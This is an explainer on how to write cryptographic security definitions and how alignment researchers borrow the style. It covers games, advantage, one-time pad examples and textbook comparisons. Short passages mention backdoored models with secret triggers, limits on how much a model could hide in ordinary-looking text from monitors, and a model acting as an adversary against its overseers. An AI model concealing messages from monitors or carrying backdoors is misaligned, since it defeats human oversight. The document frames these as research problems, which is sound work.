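# Teaching Alignment Newcomers to Write Cryptographic Definitions

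## What a cryptographic security definition says

Cryptography is the study of methods for communicating and computing that keep working while someone tries to defeat them. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have written down what "keep working" means in a standard form called a security definition. It states precisely what an adversary must fail to do, except with small probability. The adversary is any algorithm that tries to defeat the system within stated limits on time and access. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, want newcomers to learn to write definitions in this form without first becoming cryptographers.

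Encryption, cryptography's classical problem, is the clearest example of this form. It uses a secret string of bits, the key, to turn a message into a scrambled text, the ciphertext. Anyone who has the key can turn the ciphertext back into the message. Someone who sees the ciphertext but doesn't have the key should learn nothing about the message.

### The four parts

Cryptographers turn the intuition that an adversary "should learn nothing" into a definition by fixing the syntax, the correctness condition, the adversary's powers and the winning condition.

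The syntax is the list of algorithms in a scheme, with their inputs and outputs. Kamara (2017), in *A Brief Introduction to Cryptography*, compares it to a programming interface. Encryption with one shared key has three algorithms: KeyGen outputs a random key *k*; Enc takes *k* and a message *m* and outputs a ciphertext *c*; Dec takes *k* and *c* and outputs a message. The syntax does not cover how good the scheme is, which newcomers tend to find odd. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, gives the example of a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string (the seed) into a longer one meant to look random. Under Rogaway's syntax, a function that outputs 200 zeros for every seed is still a pseudorandom generator, though a worthless one. Rogaway argues that nobody can define what an object is supposed to do before defining what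 it is.

The correctness condition requires a scheme to do its job when nobody attacks it. For encryption, Dec(*k*, Enc(*k*, *m*)) must equal *m* for every key *k* and every message *m*. Engineering LibreTexts' *How to Write a Security Definition* has two degenerate schemes that are worth showing to a class. In the first, Enc outputs a row of zeros for every message, so the scheme has the right syntax but fails correctness. The condition is needed because this scheme keeps every message perfectly secret and would otherwise count as excellent encryption. In the second, Enc returns the message unchanged, so the scheme is correct but hides nothing.

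The adversary's powers are the first part of the definition to involve an attacker. *Formal Models for Cryptography*, a handout for students who are not training as cryptographers, separates the adversary's access from its computing power. The adversary may see only ciphertexts, or it may also obtain encryptions of messages it picks (a chosen-plaintext attack), or decryptions as well. It may usually use randomness but is limited to polynomial time, meaning that its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the key length. The adversary also knows every algorithm in the scheme, and only the key is secret, a rule that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883.

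These choices are deliberately pessimistic. Joy of Cryptography's *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset*, a textbook's opening chapter, lets the adversary choose the messages, on the reasoning that a scheme which survives this also survives in a real system, where an attacker has less influence. The guarantee does not cover attacks that use powers the definition leaves out. The chapter's list of omissions for its simplest scheme includes attackers who alter the ciphertext in transit, time the computer's work or measure how much electricity it draws.

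The last part of the definition is the winning condition. If the adversary wins only by recovering the message, the definition is too weak, because it allows schemes that leak facts about the message. *Formal Models for Cryptography* gives the example of a scheme that leaks only whether the message, read as a number, is odd or even. If the message is either "attack" or "retreat", that leak reveals which, because in the usual computer encoding "attack" is odd and "retreat" is even. A stronger definition lets the adversary choose two messages and try to tell their encryptions apart. If any property of the message leaks, some adversary can win by choosing one message that has the property and one that lacks it. Cryptographers call this goal indistinguishability, meaning that no permitted adversary can tell the two cases apart with more than a small advantage.

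### One finished definition

Written as code, the adversary's powers and the winning condition become a security game, a short program that interacts with the adversary and decides whether it has won. Here is the game for one-time secrecy, with *A* as the adversary:

```
one_time_secrecy(A):
    (m0, m1) := A.choose()     // two messages of equal length
    k := KeyGen()              // A never sees k
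    b := fair coin flip        // 0 or 1, hidden from A
    c := Enc(k, m_b)           // encrypt m0 or m1
    g := A.guess(c)            // A sees c and outputs 0 or 1
    A wins if g = b

advantage(A) := 2 * Pr[A wins] - 1
```

A scheme has one-time secrecy if every permitted adversary has an advantage close to 0. The game is "one-time" because it calls Enc once for each key.

The messages must have equal length because ordinary encryption does not hide length. Without that restriction the adversary could submit one word and one whole book and look at the size of the ciphertext. That would be a trivial win, a way of winning that does not correspond to a real failure, and overlooking one is a common way for a draft definition to go wrong. (Length does matter in some applications, and Kamara notes that users can then pad messages to a fixed size.)

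An adversary's advantage is twice its probability of winning, minus one. This puts guessing, which wins half the time, at 0 and certain victory at 1. More generally, security means that the probability of some event stays very close to a target, typically 0 or 1/2 (Shoup, 2004).

XOR outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they agree. Let Enc XOR each bit of the message with the matching bit of the key, and let Dec do the same to the ciphertext. The scheme is correct because XORing twice with the same key gives back the message. But suppose KeyGen has a fault that makes the first bit of the key 0 with probability 3/4, while the other bits are fair coin flips.

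An adversary can exploit this by submitting 000 as *m0* and 100 as *m1*, then giving the first bit of the ciphertext as its guess.

| Hidden bit *b* | First key bit | Probability | First ciphertext bit (the guess) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 | wrong |

The adversary is right with probability 3/8 + 3/8 = 3/4, so its advantage is 2 × 3/4 − 1 = 1/2. No other adversary does better against this scheme, because the remaining ciphertext bits are fair coin flips whatever the message is.

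The same figure can be calculated another way. This adversary outputs 1 with probability 3/4 when *b* is 1 and 1/4 when *b* is 0, and the difference is again 1/2. Rogaway defines advantage this way, as the gap between the adversary's behaviour in two games, and the two formulas always agree. If the adversary outputs 1 with probability *p*₁ when *b* is 1 and *p*₀ when *b* is 0, it wins with probability ½*p*₁ + ½(1 − *p*₀), and doubling that and subtracting one gives *p*₁ − *p*₀.

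Not every source uses this scale. *Formal Models for Cryptography* defines advantage as the distance between the probability of winning and 1/2, which gives the same adversary 1/4. The choice makes no substantive difference, but learners who aren't warned about it may mistake the discrepancy between two sets of notes for an arithmetic error.

If KeyGen is repaired so that every bit of the key is a fair coin flip, the scheme becomes the one-time pad and the advantage drops to exactly 0. For any message and any ciphertext, exactly one key encrypts that message to that ciphertext. That key is the XOR of the two, and KeyGen produces it with probability 1/2ⁿ for *n*-bit messages. Every ciphertext is therefore equally likely whichever message the game encrypted, so seeing the ciphertext doesn't help even an adversary with unlimited time.

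A small flaw in a scheme can also give an adversary a larger advantage on longer messages. An exercise in Joy of Cryptography uses a key in which every bit is 1 with probability 0.6. On a one-bit message, the best adversary wins with probability 0.6, an advantage of 0.2. With three-bit messages, an adversary can submit 000 and 111, then guess 000 if most of the ciphertext bits are 1 and 111 otherwise. This wins when at least two of the three key bits are 1, which happens with probability 0.648, for an advantage of about 0.3.

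Whether a scheme is secure depends on what the adversary can do as well as on the scheme itself. Kamara's game for chosen-plaintext attacks adds one power to the game above: before and after the adversary receives *c*, it may ask for encryptions of any messages it likes under the same key. Against the one-time pad with a fixed key, the adversary asks for the encryption of *m0* and compares it with *c*. The hidden bit is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The adversary's advantage is therefore 1, compared with 0 against the same Enc in the one-time game. Kamara points out that this attack defeats any scheme that always encrypts a given message to the same ciphertext, so schemes that meet the stronger definition must use fresh randomness or keep a record of what they have already encrypted.

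### How small is small

The one-time pad needs a key as long as the message, which makes it impractical for most uses. Schemes with shorter keys cannot reach an advantage of exactly 0, because an adversary can always guess a key at random and will occasionally be right. Cryptographers therefore require the advantage to be small, and they use two conventions to define "small".

In the asymptotic convention, the key length *n* can grow, and every polynomial-time adversary's advantage must be negligible, meaning that for every constant *c* it eventually drops below 1/*n*ᶜ and stays there. Kamara justifies this threshold by explaining that an adversary that succeeds with probability 1/*n*³ could repeat its attack *n*⁴ times, still in polynomial time, and almost certainly succeed at least once, whereas repeating an attack with a negligible chance of success polynomially many times still gives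 only a negligible chance. The function 2⁻ⁿ is negligible. For scale, Garg (2026), in *A Course in Theory of Cryptography*, compares 2⁻¹²⁸ with the chance of a person being struck by lightning twice.

Under the concrete convention, which Rogaway helped to popularise, a definition defines the adversary's advantage but sets no threshold at which a scheme counts as "secure". A theorem then bounds the advantage of an adversary with given resources, and the user decides whether that bound is small enough. Rogaway admits that someone with a little experience can translate between the conventions, but argues that the concrete one needs fewer nested "for every … there exists" clauses and less complexity theory. That seems a good reason to start there for a learner who wants to pick up this way of writing and doesn't plan to prove theorems in cryptography.

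### Definition, scheme and assumption

Newcomers often confuse three things that a sentence like "this encryption is secure" leaves out. The definition is the standard, such as the game above. The scheme is a particular set of algorithms that may or may not meet it. The hardness assumption is a claim, not yet proven, that no efficient algorithm solves some problem. According to Kamara, a security proof usually shows that a scheme is secure relative to a specific definition, against a given model of the adversary and under a particular assumption.

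A scheme with a short key has a definition, an assumption and a proof. Suppose a pseudorandom generator *G* stretches 100 bits to 200. The key is a random 100-bit seed, and Enc XORs the message with *G* of that seed. The definition is still one-time secrecy, now restricted to efficient adversaries. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell *G*'s output on a random seed from 200 random bits. The proof is a reduction that turns any successful attack on the scheme into a successful attack on *G*.

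Without the word "efficient", the assumption would be false, because an algorithm that tries all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds can distinguish *G*'s output from random bits with an advantage of at least 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If *G* is Rogaway's generator of zeros, the ciphertext is the message, so the adversary's advantage is 1. This happens even though the scheme still has the right syntax and decrypts correctly, and the definition is still good.

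Distinguishing the three is useful in practice because they fail in different ways. An attack within the rules of the game breaks the scheme but doesn't show that the definition is wrong. If the assumption is false, the proof no longer supports the scheme, even if nobody knows how to break it yet. A badly chosen definition is harder to notice because the theorem stays true but doesn't protect anyone, as when someone proves one-time secrecy for a scheme and then uses one key for a thousand messages.

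Cryptographers can prove the one-time pad secure without assumptions, but doing so for other ciphers is much harder. According to *Formal Models for Cryptography*, proving without assumptions that an ordinary cipher withstands chosen-plaintext attacks would also settle the P versus NP problem, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Cryptographers therefore base their schemes on conjectures about well-studied problems. One that Garg lists is the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find *x* given *g* and *gˣ* in a suitable mathematical group.

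### Where the style came from, and why alignment researchers use it

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced this way of working in 1982, in research on encryption that contributed to their Turing Award. Before then, Rogaway writes, cryptography consisted of schemes and attacks, and the only reason to trust a scheme was that clever people had failed to break it. Goldwasser and Micali defined what it means to keep a message private, gave an encryption scheme, and proved by reduction that the scheme met the definition under an assumption. Rogaway concedes that this account simplifies the history, since others were working on a different problem at nearly the same time.

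Rogaway also holds that definitions are worth having even without theorems, because they let people say exactly what they expect of an object and often make an obscure problem clear. Much of alignment has no theorems. Goldwasser is now an expert adviser to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute runs with an international group of backers. In a statement on the institute's page for the fund, she calls approaches that seek provable guarantees of alignment "absolutely fundamental".

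A newcomer is likely to meet the style in the Alignment Project's research agenda. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports a July 2025 launch, more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and £27 million in total funding. Applications have closed, and the Institute says on the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. The agenda is still online as a list of open problems, which *Our priority research areas* arranges by discipline, roughly from most theoretical to most empirical.

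Two of those disciplines explicitly call for definitions. Under cryptography, the UK AI Security Institute's *Information Theory and Cryptography* includes the question of whether researchers can improve on existing "formal notions of defendability against backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it misbehave on inputs carrying a secret trigger. The document also includes the problem of finding limits on how much a model could conceal in ordinary-looking text. People who monitor a model by reading its output depend on such limits.

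The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* goes further and offers a draft definition. It concerns debate, a training method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. Existing theorems about one form of debate show that the winning claims are mostly correct, but they guarantee nothing on questions that have no perfect answer, where the most we can ask for is the model's honest best guess. The Institute therefore asks for a formal definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness. Its "initial guess" is that no small circuit (an algorithm below a certain size) should do more than slightly better than chance at distinguishing runs in which the system answers correctly from runs in which it does not. The small circuits are the adversary, distinguishing the runs is the winning condition, and "slightly better than chance" is the bound on the advantage. The Institute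 leaves open which definitions of honesty would be useful.

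## What alignment researchers find useful in cryptography, and what they leave out

The UK AI Security Institute's draft definition of honesty has an adversary, a winning condition and a bound on the advantage. But it contains no cipher, so someone who has never studied an encryption scheme could read it. Anyone teaching this style to newcomers therefore has to decide how much cryptography to teach with it.

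Nobody seems to have surveyed alignment researchers on which parts of cryptography they find useful. The closest is *Expert Survey* (2025), which is about which areas of AI safety research deserve priority, including "theoretical foundations", but not about what a researcher should study. The evidence is testimony from a handful of people between 2013 and 2026, in forum answers, lecture slides, a talk and some job advertisements. Several of them trained in theory and recommend something close to what they studied, so their advice deserves slightly less weight. They disagree about whether the useful part of cryptography is its habit of formalizing or its suspicious attitude, and some doubt that cryptography is closely comparable to alignment.

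### The habit of formalizing

Paul Christiano, who led the theory team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), took questions online on 30 April and 1 May 2021. In *AMA*, a reader asked which part of theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what algorithms can and can't do, would help alignment most. Christiano's first choice was learning theory, which studies when a program that has learned from examples will also do well on new ones. He added that any field where people design and analyse algorithms gives useful practice, especially if they work with "fuzzy definitions" or turn intuitive problems into formal ones. He thought cryptography was particularly good for this, along with online algorithms (which must act before they have seen all their input) and algorithmic game theory.

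People who cite this answer in favour of cryptography should also mention that Christiano ranked learning theory first. He expected "much less bang for your buck" from such practice than from learning theory, especially for people who only learn about a field and do no research in it, such as newcomers reading a cryptography textbook. If he is right, a course should have newcomers write and repair their own definitions from early on, since that is the closest a beginner gets to research. Learning theory is also his own subject. MATS's *Paul Christiano*, a profile on the site of a training programme for alignment researchers, lists his doctorate as statistical learning theory.

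The practice he had in mind doesn't need any cryptography. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, which draws mostly on conversations with Christiano, describes it as a loop. The researcher picks a task, works out by hand what should happen in a few cases, writes a general algorithm that gives those results, and then looks for a case where the algorithm does something unwanted. After finding one, the researcher refines the algorithm or the idea of what was wanted. The cases have to be exact. A set of 1,000-bit strings from a stated random process, where a string counts as a "dog" if its first 50 bits are all 1, is a better case than "pictures of animals, some of which are dogs".

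The essay's sorting example shows why exactness helps. If a method must sort *n* items in fewer than 2*n* log₂ *n* comparisons, it must sort four items in fewer than 16, so a single run on the list 4, 2, 1, 3 may be enough to show that it fails. If the number of comparisons must only grow in proportion to *n* log *n*, no single list can show that a method fails, because the constant is unstated. A requirement that the method be "fast enough" is even harder to test. The two conventions for a small advantage differ in the same way. One attack can contradict a numerical bound, but no attack at a single key length can contradict a claim that the advantage is negligible.

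Cryptographers themselves describe the transferable part in similar terms, with the adversary added. The MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, in *Cryptography and AI*, a set of slides from 2025, argues that his field has a role in making AI trustworthy. He credits it with definitions, proofs by reduction, ways of turning hard problems into useful systems, and adversarial thinking, which he boils down to three questions:

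- What access does the adversary have?
- What are her goals?
- What measures her success?

The one-time secrecy game answers all three, and a chosen-plaintext attack on the one-time pad changes only the first answer.

The questions are easy to remember, and a student can apply them to almost any system. But they assume someone has already defined the syntax, and none of them covers whether the system works when nobody is attacking it. A student who had only these questions could write a security definition that a chatbot would meet by refusing every request, just as an encryption scheme can keep messages secret by outputting only zeros. A teacher who uses the list should add a question about what the system consists of and another about what it must do when nobody is attacking it.

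Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) restore the missing parts in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, the slides for the first lecture of an MIT course, given on 3 February. Their recipe is to define the task, model the adversary, define what makes a solution secure, build one, and prove it secure if some assumption holds. They propose the same recipe for machine learning, with "trustworthy" in place of "secure". They tell students to prepare for the worst strategy that an adversary with limited computing time could choose.

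The recipe also covers the case where a proof shows that no solution can meet the definition. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan then advise weakening the definition, weakening the adversary or looking for a new kind of assumption. Cryptographers did the first two to make encryption with short keys possible. Researchers who follow the recipe use an impossibility result to decide which line of the definition to rewrite, whereas beginners often take it as the end of a project.

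The two lecturers think cryptography's adversaries and definitions apply to both theory and practice. They think its methods could in principle apply to both as well, but run into efficiency problems at scale. If they are right, newcomers can learn the most widely applicable parts with the least effort.

Some alignment researchers take all of theoretical computer science, not just cryptography, as a model for their field. They reason that the systems they worry about most don't exist yet, so nobody can run the decisive experiment. Theoretical computer scientists are used to learning things without experiments, for example by showing that one problem is at least as hard as another.

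These researchers apply reductions to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people want once someone optimizes hard for it. They use one to answer the common objection that the law assumes a fixed true objective, whereas human values keep changing. A fixed target is a special case of a changing one, so any method that could hit every changing target could hit every fixed one. If fixed targets are hard to hit, changing targets as a class are at least as hard. The argument applies only to the class as a whole, so human values might still change in a way that makes them easier to target. Its supporters concede that people dispute whether the changing case is harder.

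They similarly compare the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's competence doesn't fix its goals, to the known barriers in the P versus NP problem, which are proofs that certain techniques cannot settle the question alone. The thesis likewise blocks arguments that AI will turn out well purely because it will be clever. These comparisons make the arguments easier to follow and to attack, but they are weaker as evidence for what to teach, because the comparisons with computer science were made after the arguments.

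Hiring criteria are also evidence of what alignment researchers find useful, since an employer has something to lose by choosing badly. Neither of two advertisements from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) names cryptography. *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, from the 2023 round, asks for a strong theoretical background "in math, physics or computer science, for example" and does not require previous work on alignment. Candidates took a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles. The other advertisement, from late 2025, asks for a strong mathematical background and mentions theoretical computer science, the theory of machine learning and theoretical physics.

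The 2023 document describes much of the work as lying between fully formal problems and informal questions. Its reason for formalizing is that researchers who study the insides of neural networks rely on concepts, such as a "feature", that they have defined only informally. But a puzzle test can't show whether someone is good at formalizing such concepts, because puzzles come with their definitions already written.

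### The adversarial attitude

Others think the mathematics is mostly beside the point. The clearest statement of this is a 2013 comment on *Book Review* (So8res, 2013), a post about a set theory textbook. So8res was working through a list of courses recommended by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment research group. When one reader suggested that the list might include something on cryptography but couldn't recommend a book, an anonymous commenter proposed *Cryptography Engineering*, a book for engineers by Niels Ferguson, Bruce Schneier and Tadayoshi Kohno. The commenter wrote that most of the lessons lie in "the right adversarial mindset", which Schneier calls "professional paranoia".

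The commenter still wanted learners to pick up some mathematics afterwards, "mostly group theory", so they could read research papers. That seems like the wrong mathematics to keep for someone who wants to write definitions, because groups come into cryptography mainly through particular hardness assumptions, such as the discrete logarithm problem. The one-time secrecy game uses coin flips and probabilities, but no groups.

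*Applied Cryptography Engineering* (2013), a favourable review of the recommended book, reports that readers come away intending to use AES, a standard cipher, in one of two standard modes, with properly random inputs and a standard check against tampering. That is good advice for a programmer, but it doesn't help someone wondering whether a language model is hiding something. The reviewer also praises the book because a reader can "read backwards" from its defences to learn how to attack, which is presumably the quality the commenter was after. Learning this will make a student better at breaking other people's definitions, but the comment contains nothing about writing one.

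*AI safety mindset*, a page written for alignment readers, illustrates the attitude with a story about a programmer who invents a very fast cipher based on XOR. The cipher is trivial to crack, but the programmer hasn't noticed because they picture an adversary who sees random-looking bits and gives up. The page calls this a failure of perspective-taking, since the programmer never searches for a break the way a determined and clever opponent would.

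If such a cipher uses the same key *k* for two messages, the ciphertexts are *c*₁ = *m*₁ XOR *k* and *c*₂ = *m*₂ XOR *k*. XORing them cancels the key and leaves *m*₁ XOR *m*₂, so an adversary who knows or guesses the first message can read the second.

A formal definition would have saved the programmer only if it was a good one. Someone who imagines the adversary giving up can just as easily write a game in which the adversary sees only one ciphertext. With a random key as long as the message, the cipher would pass that game and still leak on the second message. Writing a game forces its author to specify the adversary's access, but whether that access is realistic depends on the author's attitude. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* lists habits that MIRI thinks the two fields share, including a presumption that a scheme will fail, a willingness to submit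 it to outside scrutiny, and "reaching for formalism."

### Where the comparison with cryptography weakens

Some AI safety researchers who favour experimental work object that security in practice doesn't resemble cryptography much. Practitioners rarely seek airtight guarantees and instead try to make attacks harder, one improvement at a time. Even RSA, a long-established encryption scheme, rests on the belief that nobody can factor large numbers efficiently. Encryption is also a small part of keeping information safe, since a proof about an algorithm doesn't show how to keep the private key private. In their view, theory also explains less about deep learning than about ciphers. Others reply that the search for rigorous guarantees under stated assumptions has produced much that practitioners now rely on, and that some alignment theory already reasons in a cryptographic style.

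The point about RSA is less damaging than it seems, because it casts doubt on an assumption but not on the definition. The point about private keys is harder to answer, because the powers an attacker might have over a deployed AI system are much harder to list than those of someone intercepting a message. The lack of theory for deep learning mostly affects the last step of the recipe, the proof. A researcher can still define what counts as a successful attack on a model and measure how often attacks succeed without proving anything.

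In *Call for suggestions*, posted in July 2025, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak asked for ideas for a graduate course on AI safety. He wanted to draw on other fields, and named software security, aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control, but not cryptography. One person suggested material on how a weaker agent can trust a stronger one. Barak answered that such questions were close to his background in computational complexity, but that he planned to keep the course "very empirical". The reply was that rigorous empirical science needs some theory, and that Barak hadn't taught cryptography in a purely empirical way either.

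Barak's answer deserves some weight because he chose to leave out what he was trained in, while most of the others cited here recommend what they know. Still, he was planning a broad course that included policy and forecasting, and wasn't deciding whether students should learn to write definitions. He also kept theory as an entry requirement. *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025), the course page, requires proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory.

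Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who spent two years working on alignment at OpenAI, thinks the trouble lies in the thing to be defined. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the written version of a talk he gave at a UK AI Security Institute workshop on 29 October 2025, he admits that after several years he has no systematic answer to what theorists can contribute, only a collection of cases. Theorems about how a weak verifier can check a strong prover assume that someone has already stated the claim mathematically. He asks how anyone would do that for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and adds: "Isn't that, like, 90% of the problem?"

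His cases are more encouraging than that remark, and several are problems of definition. One began when Christiano asked how hard it is to distinguish two kinds of neural network by their weights alone. The first kind has purely random weights, and the second gives at least one positive output number for every input. Aaronson and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, worked out when the question makes sense, but they didn't answer it.

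The difficulty was the activation function, the rule that each artificial neuron applies to its input. With some activation functions, a random network gives nearly the same output whatever the input is. The two kinds of network are then usually impossible to tell apart and occasionally trivial to tell apart, and neither case is interesting. For networks exponentially wider than they are deep, Aaronson and Dunbar proved that the outputs on different inputs become close to independent exactly when the activation function averages zero on normally distributed input. ReLU, a very common activation function, doesn't meet this condition, but it does if one subtracts a suitable constant. Although the work didn't involve a cipher, checking that a question isn't empty before trying to answer it is the same discipline as checking a cryptographic game for trivial wins.

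In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), Villa, Kohno (a co-author of *Cryptography Engineering*) and colleagues try to do what Aaronson doubts can be done, and run into the difficulty he describes. They want to give AI a list of algorithms, a correctness condition and a security game, all of which the 2013 commenter thought secondary. They concede that nobody can define correctness or usefulness by an algorithm for a general-purpose assistant. Their example is a user who asks "what is my next meeting?" and gets the correct but useless answer that it is the one after the current meeting.

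Alignment researchers get around the difficulty of defining a good answer by assuming a predicate, a test that returns true or false for each answer, and building the security game on top of it. The predicate can combine a test for helpfulness with a separate test for harmlessness, and the game specifies whether the adversary may see the model, tamper with its training data or insert text into its prompts. This division of labour is reasonable because a team can study the adversary's powers carefully while disagreeing about what a good answer is. But the guarantee is only as good as the predicate, and defining it is most of what alignment researchers find difficult.

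Villa and colleagues also define security as protection against malicious actors "other than the model itself". They class harm from the model's own shortcomings as safety, although their game is meant to serve both. Many alignment researchers are concerned with the model itself as the malicious actor. In encryption, the algorithm is fixed code that the designers wrote, and the adversary is someone else. When a model might be working against its overseers, the question about access is an odd one, because the adversary is already part of the system and may know more about it than the people writing the definition. The three questions still apply, but examples from encryption give students little practice in answering them for this case.

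### What a teacher could drop

None of these people was designing a course on definitions, so readers have to infer most of what they would leave out from what they don't mention.

| Source | What it keeps | What it leaves out | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter under So8res's review, 2013 | Adversarial attitude, some group theory | Most of the mathematics; designing one's own protocols | Stated |
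| Christiano, 2021 | Practice in formalizing fuzzy problems | Any particular topic within cryptography | Inferred |
| *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* | Exact cases and counterexamples | Cryptography altogether | Inferred |
| Alignment Research Center, 2023 | General theoretical background | Cryptography as a requirement | Inferred |
| *Call for suggestions*, 2025 | Experiments, code, research papers | Most theory, including Barak's own field | Stated |
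| Vaikuntanathan, 2025 | Definitions, reductions, hard problems, adversarial thinking | How ciphers work inside | Inferred |
| Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2026 | The recipe, hardness assumptions | Number theory, except as a source of examples | Inferred |

A cryptographer addressing a machine-learning audience may skip ciphers for lack of time, or because the audience can look them up, so the omission is only weak evidence that the audience doesn't need them. The case for dropping number theory is somewhat stronger. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan explain one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, with two examples from number theory, then offer problems about lattices (regular grids of points) and about learning as alternatives. Any of these would serve, so a student can follow the recipe without knowing how the number-theoretic examples work.

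Whether to include protocols is the least settled question. The 2013 commenter describes designing and implementing secure protocols as cryptography's main application to AI, but in the next paragraph tells everyone except professional cryptographers not to design any. Nobody here objects to including probability. Barak requires it even for an empirical course, and students can't calculate an advantage without it.

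How much more cryptography to teach depends on what the student wants to work on. The UK AI Security Institute, in its call for research on cryptography and information theory, treats cryptography largely as a source of tools and hardness results, for instance to show when nobody could detect a backdoor. A newcomer who wants to work on those problems will also need to learn hardness assumptions and reductions, which require much more knowledge of cryptography than reading or drafting a definition does.

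## Choosing a textbook or set of notes

A newcomer who wants to read and draft definitions needs only a small part of an ordinary cryptography textbook. For most, the best starting point is *The Joy of Cryptography* (2026) by Mike Rosulek. About 120 of its 704 pages are enough to reach chosen-plaintext attacks. Readers used to writing proofs would benefit from adding a harder book, and those who have forgotten what a random variable is are better off starting with an easier one.

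### Success games and pairs of programs

Textbook authors disagree about the form a definition should take. Some, including Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, write a success game and limit how often the adversary may win it, as in the one-time secrecy game.

Rosulek writes every definition as a pair of programs, which he calls libraries in the preface to his 2021 edition (still online as LibreTexts' *Preface*). The two libraries offer the same subroutines but work differently inside, and the adversary is any program that calls those subroutines. A scheme is secure if no adversary can tell which library it is calling.

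For secrecy the choice hardly matters, because the two ways of calculating the advantage always agree. It matters more when the adversary has to produce something, as in an attack on a message authentication code, a short tag showing that a message came from someone who holds the key. In a success game, the adversary wins by producing a valid tag for a message that the key holder never tagged. Rosulek instead requires that no adversary can distinguish the real tag-checking subroutine from one that always answers "false". If the adversary submits only tags it made itself, only a successful forgery reveals the difference, so the two definitions are equivalent, though a beginner may need a while to see that.

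Rosulek concedes in the 2021 preface that one standard goal, collision resistance, was hard to define this way. Collision resistance means that it is difficult to find two inputs for which a function gives the same output, and he doubted that his version was easy to use or interpret. Chris Brzuska and Valtteri Lipiäinen also prefer pairs of programs in *Companion to Cryptographic Primitives, Protocols and Proofs* (2025), but they find it more intuitive to define integrity as a search for a forgery. Many of the failures that alignment newcomers want to define also involve a search, such as finding an input that makes a model misbehave, so someone who learns Rosulek's form should read a few success games as well.

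Rosulek's first definition of a secure cipher also requires more than secrecy. In chapter 1 of Joy of Cryptography, a cipher is secure if its ciphertexts are uniformly distributed, which he calls "random junk". Suppose we add a 0 to the end of every one-time pad ciphertext. The new scheme hides messages just as well, so every adversary still has advantage 0 in the one-time secrecy game. But it fails Rosulek's definition, because the last bit is always 0 in a real ciphertext and 0 only half the time in a random string. A program that checks that bit can therefore tell the two apart with advantage 1/2.

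The stricter test suits ciphers but works poorly for AI systems, because their outputs are supposed to mean something. Section 2.7 of the 2026 edition compares "real-or-random" definitions like this one with "left-or-right" definitions like the one-time secrecy game. The section is starred, which usually marks optional material, but it is worth reading for anyone learning to write definitions.

### One definition in two books

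Nearly all the standard texts define a pseudorandom generator, the function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string. Rosulek's definition compares two libraries with one subroutine each:

```
PRG-real                          PRG-rand

query():                          query():
    s := random λ-bit string          r := random (λ+ℓ)-bit string
    return G(s)                       return r
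```

In LibreTexts' *Definitions*, a page from the 2021 edition, *G* is a deterministic function that turns λ bits into λ + ℓ bits, with ℓ greater than 0. *G* is a secure pseudorandom generator if the two libraries are indistinguishable, meaning that for any polynomial-time program that calls `query`, the probability of outputting 1 differs by at most a negligible amount between the two libraries.

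Oded Goldreich of the Weizmann Institute gives the same object a more traditional definition in *Foundations of Cryptography* (2001), a two-volume graduate text. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm *G* that meets two conditions:

1. Expansion: there is a function ℓ, with ℓ(*n*) > *n* for every *n*, such that *G* turns every *n*-bit seed into a string of ℓ(*n*) bits.
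2. Pseudorandomness: for every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm *D*, every positive polynomial *p* and all sufficiently large *n*, the probability that *D* outputs 1 on *G*(*s*), for a random *n*-bit seed *s*, differs by less than 1/*p*(*n*) from the probability that *D* outputs 1 on a random string of ℓ(*n*) bits.

An insecure generator shows how to use each definition. Let *G*(*s*) be the seed followed by the XOR of its bits. The XOR of all the output bits is then always 0, whereas for a random string it is 0 half the time. Under Rosulek's definition, the attack is a program that calls `query` once, XORs the bits and outputs 1 if the result is 0. The program outputs 1 with probability 1 in one library and 1/2 in the other, so the libraries are distinguishable. Under Goldreich's definition, *D* is the same test. Showing that *G* fails also requires choosing a polynomial, and *p*(*n*)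 = *n* works because the gap of 1/2 is at least 1/*n* for every *n* ≥ 2.

Rosulek's version makes it easy to see what the adversary can access. The seed exists only inside the subroutine, so the adversary never sees it. A learner can work out that if both libraries also returned a seed, the adversary could run *G* on it and compare the result with the string. The code also lets the adversary call `query` as often as it likes, whereas Goldreich's *D* receives a single string. The two definitions are equivalent for efficient adversaries, but showing this takes a proof that replaces the answers one at a time and bounds the advantage from *q* calls by *q* times the single-call advantage. If no efficient program gains more than 2⁻⁴⁰ from one string, a million strings give an advantage of at most about 2⁻²⁰. Goldreich spends part of a lecture on this step, which readers of Rosulek's definition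 may never notice.

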